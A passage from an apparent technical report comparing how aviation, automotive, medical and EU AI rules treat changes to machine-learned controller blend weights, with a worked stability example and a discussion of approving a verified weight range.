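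Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a blend of the triple-integrator controllers C and D, in which D has a weight of 0.02. After release, its engineers want to raise that weight to 0.05. They found the weights by machine learning, so the rules for AI apply. The table shows what follows from each text.

| Text | A new fixed weight | Weights that keep adapting |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | A new version, which needs safety assurance | A research topic |
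| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | No specific rule, but new verification is the likely consequence | Outside its scope |
| ASTM F3269 | Possible if the monitor and recovery controller still cover all operation | Possible on the same condition |
| ISO 26262 | Easier within a verified range; otherwise impact analysis and new verification | No specific rule for blends |
| FDA change control plan | No new submission if the plan covers the change and the tests succeed | Possible if the plan covers automatic updates |
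| EU AI Act, where it applies directly | Not substantial if planned in the initial assessment | Not substantial if determined in advance and documented |

This seemingly small change crosses the blend's stability limit of 0.033. At 0.05 the swings double in size about every 17 seconds, so they grow by only 23% in a five-second test, which could easily miss the problem. A monitor that complies with F3269 would keep the machine safe by switching to the recovery controller before the swings became dangerous, but the new blend would be useless.

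The manufacturer could have asked for approval of a range of weights from the start. For C and D, this range would have to end below the stability limit, with a margin for model error. For cart controller A and the repaired controller B, which share a certificate, the proof covers every weight from 0 to 1. An approval based on that proof could let engineers change B's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 without proving again that the cart never reaches the wall. They would still have to check that the sampling period and the brakes meet the proof's assumptions at the new weight.
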